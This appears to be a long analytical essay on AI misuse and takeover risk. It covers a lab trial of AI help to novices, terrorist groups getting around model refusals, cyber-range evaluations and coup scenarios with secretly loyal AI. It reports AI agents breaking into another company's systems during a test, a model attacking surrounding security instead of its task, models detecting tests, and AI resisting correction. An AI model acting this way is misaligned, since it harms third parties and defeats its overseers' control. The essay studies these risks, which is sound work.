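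The researchers had planned for far more successes, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. In a companion study, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant nine or ten successes in the AI group instead of about five. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so it is better evidence against very large effects than against moderate ones.

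The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% probability that the true figure lay between 0.74 and 2.62. They put the probability that AI helped at all at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less confidence than one planned in advance, but other results also suggest that AI helped. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, and it finished the cell culture task about six days sooner.

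So the models probably helped somewhat. But they did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, since 73 of the 77 people with access to them failed to complete the core tasks. On the task that required the most technical design, the models often gave wrong answers, which a novice may not know enough to recognise. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it helped less, while those without it became surer that it would have helped.

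Hong and colleagues made the work easier than a real project in some respects, because they simplified some tasks and did not require participants to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But they tested the models of mid-2025. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only in the seventh week and to Claude Opus 4.1 a little later. The leading models of late 2026 are much more capable. The researchers warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

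AI's effect on one task can also differ from its effect on a whole project. In an invented example, a project has five independent steps and a group has a 50% chance of completing each, so it finishes the project about 3% of the time. If AI makes every step 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance per step rises to 70% and the group finishes about 17% of the time, more than five times as often. But this requires AI to help with every step. If one step, such as getting hold of a material, has a 1% chance of success and AI can't improve it, the project's chance stays below 1% however good the advice is on the other steps. The danger therefore depends largely on whether advice can make the hardest step easier, and people who accept the same trial results can still disagree about that.

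### Beginners, experts and teams

Trained people and organised groups may be a greater concern than a beginner working alone. Hong and colleagues point out that people with training can discard a model's bad suggestions and ask better questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, and that the need for expertise and physical work still limits them. An organised group can do more with the same information because it can pool skills and equipment. States may gain least relative to what they can already do, but a small improvement in a well-equipped state programme could matter more in absolute terms.

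The review also warns against comparing studies directly, because some use written questions and others use laboratory work. It recommends measuring separately how AI affects finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. A model might be excellent at finding information and hardly affect physical execution. The most useful trial for assessing the misuse scenario would involve a small team with some training, and the 2025 trial provides little evidence about such a team.

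*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) calls the uncertainty about biological terrorism particularly large. It cites a December 2025 RAND paper by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey as evidence that AI may increase biological risks more than earlier studies found. If such findings hold, a successful attack could also do more harm than the 2026 paper assumes.

Developing such a weapon in a laboratory would still not give a group power over a country. A contagious disease can infect a ruler's supporters as well as his enemies, so new weapons of this kind are a more plausible source of a major strategic advantage than of a decisive one.

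### Commanding automated forces

Anyone who seizes a country by force normally needs many soldiers to obey. An order passes through several people in the chain of command, any of whom may refuse, delay or report it. This protects against small groups, which would have to persuade or deceive many people at once.

Automation weakens that protection. If one officer can direct machines that do the work of a thousand soldiers, a usurper needs the cooperation of far fewer people. An outside group would still have to gain that officer's authority or controls, and keep them after the rest of the army noticed. It would also need technicians to maintain, fuel and arm the machines. Officials and company insiders start much closer to having this access and support than a small group of outsiders does.

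The barrier to a small group gaining access to weapons is still mostly the people in the chain of command. Scharre and Depp describe AI as supporting intelligence analysis and planning in recent American operations, including those in Iran, which leaves command with officers. Williams, however, writes that governments are giving AI agents core functions with little human control, and that autonomous systems are carrying out increasingly sophisticated operations. How well the chain of command protects against a small group will depend on how many people the armed forces keep in it.

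A group could also assemble a few machines of its own instead of capturing a state's. Former members of the Nigerian jihadist movement Boko Haram say that AI played an important role when they learned to use drones as weapons. A few drones can kill people and embarrass an army, but holding a capital city against that army would be much harder.

### How terrorists already use AI

Those accounts come from the terrorism researcher Antonia Juelich, who has produced the most detailed evidence of what a violent group does with current models. Her 2026 Lawfare article, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, draws on interviews she held in summer 2025 and early 2026 with 27 former members of Boko Haram. They told her that the movement had begun to use AI years earlier.

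HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that the movement's two rival factions each set up specialist units to use AI. These units managed accounts on several commercial services, put questions to the models and passed the answers to commanders. Foreign jihadists ran training courses, including one for about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools. When a model refused a request, trained members tried to get around the refusal and often succeeded.

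Former members believed that AI had made their explosives more powerful and their attacks better coordinated. One said the group had once sent 200 fighters and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that sending 20 sometimes made more sense. Juelich did not measure how large these gains were, and she does not claim that AI enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. The laboratory trial and the productivity estimates of Anthropic's staff both suggest that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. A group that has lost many fighters would also probably change its tactics even without AI.

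All of this concerns conventional weapons. Some former members were open to weapons that cause mass casualties, but they described no attempt to use AI to obtain one. In Homeland Security News Wire's reprint of the Lawfare article, Juelich writes that known cases have not reached the mass-casualty threshold that AI safety experts warn about, but that small gains can accumulate until a group can do something new. She also writes that the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, used the programming tool Claude Code instead of a human engineer to write guidance software for a rocket.

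The Houthi case fits the misuse picture better than anything in Nigeria, because AI supplied a scarce skill to a group that already had territory, rockets and people who could launch them. A dozen people with a laptop would have had the software but no rockets to put it in.

The US Government Accountability Office reported on 18 November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked for them. This is strong evidence that the models' safeguards fail, but weaker evidence that a user could carry out an attack, because someone with a viable plan still has to find materials and helpers and avoid arrest.

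Documented terrorist plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly in 2025, according to research by Broekaert and Webber summarised in Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026). Some increase was to be expected as general use of AI grew. The count also doesn't show how many of the plotters would have planned the same attack with a search engine instead.

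### The case for expecting only gradual change

Many terrorism specialists doubt that AI will transform terrorism. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists usually prefer technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. They do experiment, but rarely at the frontiers of knowledge. The article gives the example of a Swiss timer, sold to remind motorists when their parking time was up, which the Provisional IRA used in bombs in the 1970s. It acknowledges that AI makes research and propaganda more efficient, but finds little evidence that a chatbot's answers could lead to a previously unknown form of attack.

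CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* likewise expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". In Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, similarly thinks AI is less likely to bring brand new weapons than to improve what groups can already do, which could still make them much more dangerous.

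In Nigeria, Boko Haram used AI to do familiar things better, as the sceptics would predict. But it adopted the technology within months of ChatGPT's release and built permanent units around it, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such groups treat AI as little more than a source of propaganda. If a future model could reliably help a group obtain a more destructive weapon, one like Boko Haram would already have people trained to ask for that help.

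The sceptics' case also relies on evidence from a time when unconventional weapons were neither cheap nor reliable for terrorists. Terrorists' preference for simple tools protects the public only as long as the dangerous tools are complicated. The dispute is about whether AI will make those tools simple, and the past use of simple devices such as parking timers can't settle it.

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper, Juelich and others published in October 2026, starts from the premise that a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack has happened and examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments contributed to it. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur, and two hypothetical scenarios. Making predictions like these is one way to make progress, because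 events can prove them wrong, whereas years without an attack could not refute a warning that terrorists might one day use AI to kill on a large scale. But because the predictions are about how the attack would happen, most of them may remain untested if there is no attack.

### Do capable groups want mass destruction?

Motives are another reason for doubt. Organisations with enough money, skill and discipline to use a dangerous system well usually have something to lose, such as territory, supporters or a political programme. People who want to kill at random on a huge scale can seldom keep a team together for years.

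*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into how often people attempt it, how often they succeed and how much harm a successful attack does. The argument about motives applies mainly to the number of attempts. AI could also raise the other two factors. Because the three multiply, raising each by half would more than triple the expected harm.

The argument about motives has force, but there have been exceptions. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2026) recounts that when American forces entered al-Qaeda's compounds in Afghanistan in late 2001, they found plans for chemical weapons and laboratories for research on chemical and biological agents. They also uncovered ties with Pakistani nuclear scientists. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and a great deal of money, wanted to cause mass death and killed 13 people in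 a nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both groups had the intent and considerable means but couldn't turn those means into an effective weapon. AI might supply that ability, although these cases also show that money and expertise may not be enough.

The argument also describes only the groups that are capable today. Suppose 100 organisations could build such a weapon and one of them wants to. If AI raises the number of capable organisations to 1,000 and the same proportion want to build one, ten will want to. The newcomers might be more violent than the present 100, because they could be smaller and have less to lose, or less violent, if most of them are ordinary companies and laboratories. So the fact that few of today's capable groups want such a weapon is reassuring only if AI doesn't greatly increase the number of capable groups.

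A group that wants power might want a weapon only as a threat, as governments do, rather than to cause mass destruction. More people could therefore be interested in getting one, but they would face a harder task than a terrorist, who only needs the weapon to work once. A group that rules by threat has to prove that it has the weapon, keep it from everyone who will then be searching for it, and persuade a government that giving in will be safer than fighting.

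## What kind of AI system has become dangerous first?

Boko Haram's AI units ask questions of the same commercial services that students and programmers use. Two forecasts from the late 2010s, before such services existed, pointed to more specialised systems that would become superhuman at particular tasks before anyone built a general machine that pursued its own goals. Each forecast has turned out partly right.

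### Two forecasts of specialised AI

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected to imagining advanced AI as a single mind. He pointed out that companies mostly offer AI as services, such as translation, image recognition and search. As developers automate more of their own work, they can produce new services faster, until the services together cover almost every task at a superintelligent level, which Drexler called "comprehensive AI services". One of the services would be developing new services, so the collection could keep improving without any single program rewriting itself.

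Drexler used translation as an example of how a system could be extremely capable and still limited. A superb translation system might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. Drexler expected people to have services of this quality before anyone built an AGI that acted as an agent. He saw little reason to build one afterwards, because the services could already do anything useful that it could.

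Drexler wrote that AI services could empower bad actors. He considered it relatively tractable to deal with what AI systems might choose to do, which left the problem of what people would do with them. His future therefore resembles the misuse picture, but with a range of capable systems instead of one. He also offered the model partly as a recommendation, so if developers have built something else, they may have ignored his advice without disproving his reasoning.

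Turchin and Denkenberger put narrow AI at the start of their timeline of catastrophic risks, and said it could be superhuman at tasks such as finding software flaws. They thought the threat would grow if superintelligence came late, because there would be more networked machines that could hurt people by then. They also doubted that methods for controlling a superintelligence would help much with narrow AI, because it depends mainly on the humans around it.

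### What the cyber tests measured

Cybersecurity has the clearest record. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, has tested their hacking skills since 2023. Some of its tests are single puzzles in which the model must exploit a weakness in a target to recover hidden text. Others use a "cyber range", a simulated network that an attacker can take over only by completing many steps in order.

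One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

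A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Ten attempts are too few to say much about the difference between the versions, because chance alone could produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time if they were equally good. The newer version also finished a second range in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that range before, so this is better evidence of improvement.

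Long chains of steps also make small improvements look large. Suppose, for simplicity, that every step is equally hard and a single failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at 96.3% of the steps then finishes 30% of the time, and one that succeeds at 98.4% finishes 60% of the time. So a jump in the completion rate needn't mean a jump in skill, although an attacker would care about the completion rate.

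These ranges were easier than most real targets. AISI gave the model network access at the start, there were no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Defenders could greatly reduce the success rate. For example, if a security team had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attacker at each of 32 steps, the attacker would get through unnoticed only 19% of the time. A model that finished 60% of its undefended attempts would then finish about 12%. The 5% is an invented figure, used only for illustration.

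AISI also tracks the length of the puzzles that models can solve 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold in a year. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. But AISI had only six puzzles that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test could no longer measure the model's limits.

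AISI therefore built harder ranges. The hardest, "Zero Energy", took five months to prepare. It has stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both Astra models devised their own experiments and built or repaired tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

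This weakens the objection that models can only break into poorly protected networks. It doesn't address the objection about defenders, because Zero Energy had automatic protection software but nobody, human or AI, to respond to an attack. Help Net Security also reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's security features, that the software updates dated from before September 2026, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended.

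The findings may understate what the models can do. AISI called them "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A larger budget, better supporting software or a skilled human partner might improve the results. AISI also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which matters in the misuse scenario because a person is always part of the attack.

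Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. An attacker who will accept any target can choose a weakly defended organisation, but someone who wants to seize a particular government's weapons has to defeat that government's defences.

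### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, a policy that ties safeguards to levels of ability, to decide which test scores count as dangerous. It first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, names GPT-6 Astra as the first model at the next level, "Critical".

A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

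- It can find unknown security flaws of every degree of severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, from start to finish, when a user gives it only a general goal.

Both conditions concern only what a model can do, so a model could meet them even if it would be detected, nobody would want to use it this way, or the damage would not last. It could meet the first condition by finding flaws in the laboratory and still be a poor attacker against an alert opponent.

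Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how they had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. The experts could supervise for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra broke through the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts found that the version tested lacked some of the defences in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, and it succeeded 12 hours later. It needed less than 12 hours for the operating system.

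Irregular, an outside company, found a similar improvement. In its tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges and had no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI based its rating on success against targets it calls hardened, so the two results differ partly because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Someone who uses the word only for the world's best-protected systems could reasonably doubt that Astra meets OpenAI's definition of critical.

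A model's skills can be uneven even within its best field. In Irregular's shorter exercises, Astra averaged 100% both at finding and exploiting weaknesses and in simulated network attacks, but only 52% at evading detection. AISI's ranges didn't require evasion, which would matter most to a small group trying to break into a guarded military system.

### Did anyone train the models to hack?

If a company trained a model specifically to break into computers, it would be close to the narrow AI that Turchin and Denkenberger described. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to do this. It attributes the model's hacking abilities to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working autonomously, and says the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws.

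Only a month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them. When its researchers asked Opus 4.6 to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working attacks, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete working attack by morning.

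Carlini and colleagues work for Anthropic, which built the model, and outsiders can't easily check what went into its training. The word "explicitly" also doesn't rule out a good deal of indirect training, since a model that has practised finding and fixing mistakes in millions of lines of code has practised most of what it needs to find a security flaw. Anthropic's account is still plausible because another company saw something similar. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that Astra had advanced significantly in both programming and cybersecurity.

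Companies sometimes specialise their models. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* mentions GPT-5.5 Cyber, a security model that OpenAI offered only to security professionals. The article puts Mythos in the same category, although Anthropic introduced it as a general-purpose model. The security version of GPT-5.5 is some evidence that specialisation has value, but OpenAI apparently built it from a broadly capable model. Drexler expected the reverse, with broad ability assembled from many specialised parts.

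Hacking may have come first because its results are easy to check. Carlini and colleagues write that automatic tools can reliably separate real memory errors from false reports. All 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 reported to Firefox were genuine. A model can therefore make thousands of attempts, discard the failures and learn from the rest. A biological experiment, by contrast, may take days, and someone has to perform it.

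### Biology and its specialised tools

Biology is the field where a narrow system might still have become dangerous first. The biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink distinguishes language models from biological design tools, which are models trained on biological data to predict or propose things such as protein structures. Language models can spread existing knowledge to more people, while design tools are most useful to experts and might help them make something new.

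AI companies draw a similar line in their safety policies. OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry applies to models that could meaningfully help novices create known threats. Its "Critical" level applies to models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without people. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High but not Critical.

The High rating is a precaution. Astra passed OpenAI's mark on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge, but the company thinks two of those may have become too easy to be informative. Astra scored 56% on one set of virology questions, while virologists averaged 22%. These scores measure written answers, and in the trial with novices, few of those with access to strong models could do the work. OpenAI says further laboratory studies might change its rating.

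For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests that required predictions about unpublished experiments or data the model had not seen. Astra fell short on all four. In one, it had to predict how small changes to a well-studied human protein would affect its function. Astra scored 0.40 out of a perfect 1, below the threshold of 0.60 that OpenAI had set after consulting outside experts. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary, so the result is better evidence that Astra is well short of expert design than that a score of 0.60 would be dangerous.

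Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. It treats the model as able to help people make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but not new kinds. It had judged Mythos 5 the same way a month earlier, but said that judgement was much less clear than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

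Whether a model counts as dangerous also depends on how the company defines the threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's definition used to refer to help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the newer wording, a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording sounds harder to satisfy, so a model below the threshold today might have crossed the old one.

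General-purpose models don't yet beat specialised tools at biological design. OpenAI compared Astra's DNA designs with those of a free program built for that purpose, and Astra's were better only 11% of the time. Another predictive model judged the designs, but nobody checked in a laboratory whether they worked, and OpenAI has since retired the test for that reason. The test also covered an ordinary scientific task, so it didn't measure how dangerous the specialised program is.

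The more important development may be that general-purpose models can now use and build specialised ones. In one of OpenAI's prediction tests, a simple method based on a specialised protein model scored 0.29, while Astra, with access to that kind of model's output and thousands of measurements, scored 0.53. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, asked a version of Astra to reproduce biological AI models from published papers. According to OpenAI, its copies reached 83% of the published performance on average, up from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, a general-purpose agent will operate design tools for people who don't know how, and the two kinds of AI that Sandbrink distinguishes will be parts of one system.

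### A broad model with one dangerous skill

The clearest case so far of a dangerous system is therefore a general-purpose model that can take actions, is dangerous in one field, and falls well short of superintelligence. OpenAI's ratings for GPT-6 Astra at its release in September show this unevenness.

| Field | Rating | What the rating means |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | It can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without guidance |
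| Biology and chemistry | High, as a precaution | It might meaningfully help novices create known threats |
| AI self-improvement | Below High | It is not yet strong enough at AI research to meet OpenAI's lower threshold |

The rows use different scales, but they show that OpenAI thought the model needed the company's strictest safeguards for one skill while rating it below the first serious level for another.

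Turchin and Denkenberger picked a field that did become dangerous early, but they expected the danger to come from a program with little general intelligence. Drexler was right that people would get superhuman help with particular tasks before anyone built a self-directed superintelligence, and that companies would develop a system in one process and let customers use the result in another. But he expected the products to concentrate on particular tasks, whereas Astra can write software, answer medical questions and attack a network. In OpenAI's browser test, it worked with up to 64 subagents, which looks a little like the many cooperating services Drexler described, except that a general-purpose model coordinated them.

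This combination makes the dangerous skill hard to remove. A company could withhold a separate hacking program without affecting its other customers. But Astra's hacking skill is closely tied to the programming and reasoning that people pay for, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. OpenAI can restrict dangerous requests, but the ability remains in the model.

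A system that can act also brings forward the danger expected from a superintelligence, that the AI itself will cause harm without being told to. OpenAI says its safeguards for Astra have to cover both malicious users and harmful actions that nobody authorised. Such unauthorised action had already occurred in July, when agents in one of OpenAI's cyber tests broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI later built a simulation in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests without safeguards, and Astra never did.

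Astra's result is encouraging but doesn't show that the problem is solved. OpenAI later revised the system card to caution that a model with no failures in its tests may still be unreliable in other settings, partly because models sometimes detect that they are being tested. The July break-in matters more for comparing the two pictures, because it shows that a system can cause unauthorised harm without being a superintelligence and without a malicious user.

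### What would count against this reading

Tests against live defenders could change the assessment most. If security teams stopped Astra and its successors nearly every time, "dangerous" would mainly describe how the models perform in simulations. Irregular's evasion score suggests that is possible, at least for well-run organisations. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These attacks show that people already use AI against states, but not how much it helped, and none of them gave anyone control of a government.

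A company could also train two models of similar general ability and keep material about computer security out of one of them. If that model was a poor hacker, the danger would come more from specialised training than Anthropic's account suggests, and "narrow AI" would be a better description of the dangerous system. If it was nearly as good as the other, developers could expect further dangerous skills to appear as by-products of general ability.

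The first dangerous system could also have been a specialised one that is missing from the public record. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI publish results about commercial models, but an intelligence service with a better hacking program or a laboratory with a dangerous design tool would have good reason to keep it secret. The answer also depends on what counts as dangerous. Turchin and Denkenberger included military drones among the risks of narrow AI, and software that recognises a target needs little general ability. If danger is measured by the number of people killed, a narrow system may well have come first, though on a far smaller scale than the catastrophes they had in mind.

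The mixed case, in which a model is dangerous in only one field, may not last long. GPT-6 Astra was still below High in AI self-improvement in September, but GPT-6.2 Astra reached that level by the end of November. If other dangerous abilities follow each other that quickly, most groups could have too little time to exploit the mixed case, and the superintelligence picture would describe the following years better. But a company can still release a model with one ability and not the other, as with GPT-6.2 Sol, which is still below High in self-improvement.

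## Who would control the decisive system?

To control a system, its owner has to be able to make it do what he wants and keep other people from doing the same. Nobody can make the system do what they want in the superintelligence scenario. In the misuse scenario, the system obeys whoever can give it orders, which could be the company that built it, the company's government, individuals inside either one, thieves or the public. A company that sells a model but withholds its hacking skills from most customers is deciding who controls a dangerous ability.

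### The AI itself

The AI itself would be in control only if developers failed to give a very capable system the goals they intended and people could not correct it or switch it off. It might not have to fight people for control, as in Sotala's scenario of gradual automation. A limited system might also escape its owner, but it would have more trouble staying free while people could still find and shut down the computers it ran on.

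In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that a superintelligence nobody could control was a much greater danger than a villain owning the first one. His essay *Should AI Be Open?* responded to the founding of OpenAI, which then planned to make its work freely available. An interviewer had asked the founders whether this would empower "Dr. Evil". Sam Altman answered that many AIs in many hands would stop the occasional bad actor, just as the good majority of people contains the bad ones. Alexander replied that if Dr. Evil used a superintelligent AI, people should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because it would mean that somebody could control it.

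Alexander argued that control is the hard part because computers do what programmers tell them to do, which is often not what the programmers meant. Google Maps, for example, still occasionally suggested driving off a cliff after years of work by Google's best engineers and use by tens of millions of people. Google can fix Maps, but an AI more powerful than its makers might resist being fixed, much as people would resist aliens who claimed to have designed them and wanted to correct a mistake. If takeoff were fast, engineers would also have to test a machine about as smart as a cow and hope the results still applied once it was smarter than they were.

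Alexander therefore thought the important race was between "Dr. Good", who tests his AI for as long as it takes, and "Dr. Amoral", who isn't malicious but wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because skipping the tests saves time. If Dr. Good also publishes his results, Dr. Amoral can download them and start the machine at once. Karnofsky had worried in 2011 about an owner who was both reckless and unethical, but Alexander argued that a reckless owner would be dangerous even without malice.

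The argument depends on takeoff being fast and control being difficult. Alexander accepted that if progress were slow and control easy, it would matter who owned the AIs, and wide access would make sense. He also made an exception for a fast takeoff in which an AI could overtake the US military very quickly and still behave well. In that case, he wrote, "we actually do have to worry about Dr. Evil", but he thought open publication would still be a mistake because Dr. Evil would get the research.

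Otherwise, Alexander relied on the government to deal with ambitious owners. He expected it to act against anyone who became, say, a quarter as powerful as it was. That is a reasonable answer to fears about a company, but not about a president, who commands many of the people who would have to stop him.

### The company and its government

A company controls its model at first because it has the parameters, decides how to train the model and has access to the chips that run it. If the model is limited, the company can probably make it obey but lacks the army or police it would need to use the model to rule a country. If the model is a superintelligence, the company might not need an army or police, but it would have to make the model obey, which Alexander thought was very hard.

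A government already has soldiers and legal authority but usually doesn't have the AI model. It can buy access, demand it by law or take over the company that built the model. State control best fits the scenario in which people misuse a limited system, because a state can combine even narrow AI with the weapons and secret data it already has. To control a superintelligence, a government would need a solution to the control problem, just as a company would.

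A US congressional commission has called for a Manhattan Project for AI, which would put development under state control. This could make it harder for foreign spies and terrorists to get the technology, but it would also put the strongest AI and the army under the same leaders. The government as a whole would then control the system only if legislators and judges could still overrule those leaders.

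### Coups with the help of AI

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a few people, or even one, seize power over a country, including an established democracy. They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills most useful for taking power, such as strategy, hacking and weapons development. Such AI would have abilities close to those of a superintelligence, but the danger in their scenario comes from the people using it.

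Davidson and his co-authors start from the premise that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. Mature democracies rarely experience even an attempted military coup, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could remove this protection.

A government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's examples, an army facing a foreign threat hurriedly buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody has clearly specified which takes priority when they conflict, so the robots will carry out some illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused.

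**AI with hidden loyalties.** A system could appear to serve an institution while it secretly served someone else. The report describes how the head of an AI company might arrange this:

1. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey him.
2. He orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him.
3. Each generation builds the same loyalty into its successor.
4. The army buys systems that these AIs designed, and he can order them to act for him.

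One person could train a model to deceive its users without anyone else knowing. In 2025 this would have been very difficult, because the training took a lot of technical work and the deception was easy to discover. The authors expect it to become easier once AI does the research and fewer people are around to notice.

**Exclusive access to superhuman abilities.** A small group might not need loyal machines in the army if it alone had AI that could plan, persuade and hack better than anyone else. Davidson and his co-authors expect access to narrow in two ways. Rising costs could leave only one or a few organisations able to build the best models. Within those organisations, security rules could keep most employees from using the best models, while a chief executive or head of state demanded an exemption. In the extreme case, one person could command millions of superintelligent AIs.

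The three mechanisms can also reinforce each other. A president with exclusive access to an AI adviser might ask it how to get the army to accept machines loyal to him. A secretly loyal AI could work well for its real master and give everyone else worse advice.

This is why the report names the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. A dozen outsiders would have to steal a model or get around its safeguards, find weapons and persuade people to obey them. A president already has an army and a legal claim to its obedience, and a chief executive may be able to use a model without safeguards. Someone in either position can also take the first steps openly, since asking for a more obedient system or fuller access looks like ordinary management. A few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening,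 which is easier for someone who already commands some of those forces.

### What the coup scenario assumes

According to the report, the danger exists whether or not developers solve the problem of control. If they solve it, they can align an AI with one person instead of society. If they fail without noticing, a leader might stage a coup with an AI that only pretends to be loyal, and rule until the AI takes power from him.

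This partly answers Alexander. His villain needs an AI he can control, but a plotter only has to believe he has control to attempt a coup. The AI would still have to look obedient, because open misbehavior would deter most plotters. If the plotter is wrong about having control, he would use the AI to seize power and then lose that power to a superintelligence.

Seizing power through an AI's open or hidden loyalties also requires governments and armies to rely heavily on AI. Davidson and his co-authors expect military competition to push them to do so, but Scharre and Depp describe American forces as using AI mostly to support analysis and planning. As long as that remains true, a plotter needs human supporters. Exclusive access to an AI that is brilliant at strategy might help him find them, but each person he approaches could report him.

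A hidden loyalty also has to stay hidden. If auditors have a 20% chance of discovering it in each generation of AI, it has about a 33% chance of passing through five generations unnoticed. That chance could be higher, because auditors who miss it once may miss it again for the same reason. It could also be lower while companies still employ hundreds of researchers who might notice something odd. The scenario becomes much more plausible if AI replaces those researchers before anyone has a reliable test for hidden loyalties.

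Exclusive access requires a large lead over everyone else. Several companies now have models close to the frontier, which makes a coup by one company's leader harder. This competition is less of an obstacle to a head of state, who could pressure all the companies in the country. According to the report, the risk would be much higher with a single leading project but still serious with several.

The hardest assumption to test is that someone able to seize power this way would want to. Forethought suggests that many people might do so only if an easy opportunity arose. If so, the absence of known plots would be little evidence about the risk, but the claim would also be hard to disprove. The report's evidence is mainly invented scenarios and past coups, which depended on human supporters. Those coups support its claim that insiders are the most likely plotters better than they support its description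 of the risk as "alarmingly high".

### Thieves and the public

Someone who steals a model's parameters gets a copy, and the company still has the original. The thief would usually match the company at best, and would fall behind if the company had more chips to run the model on. Theft is more useful to someone who wants to cause a catastrophe than to someone who wants to rule, because a ruler has to stay ahead of the company. If the stolen system were close to superintelligence, a careless thief could become Alexander's Dr. Amoral.

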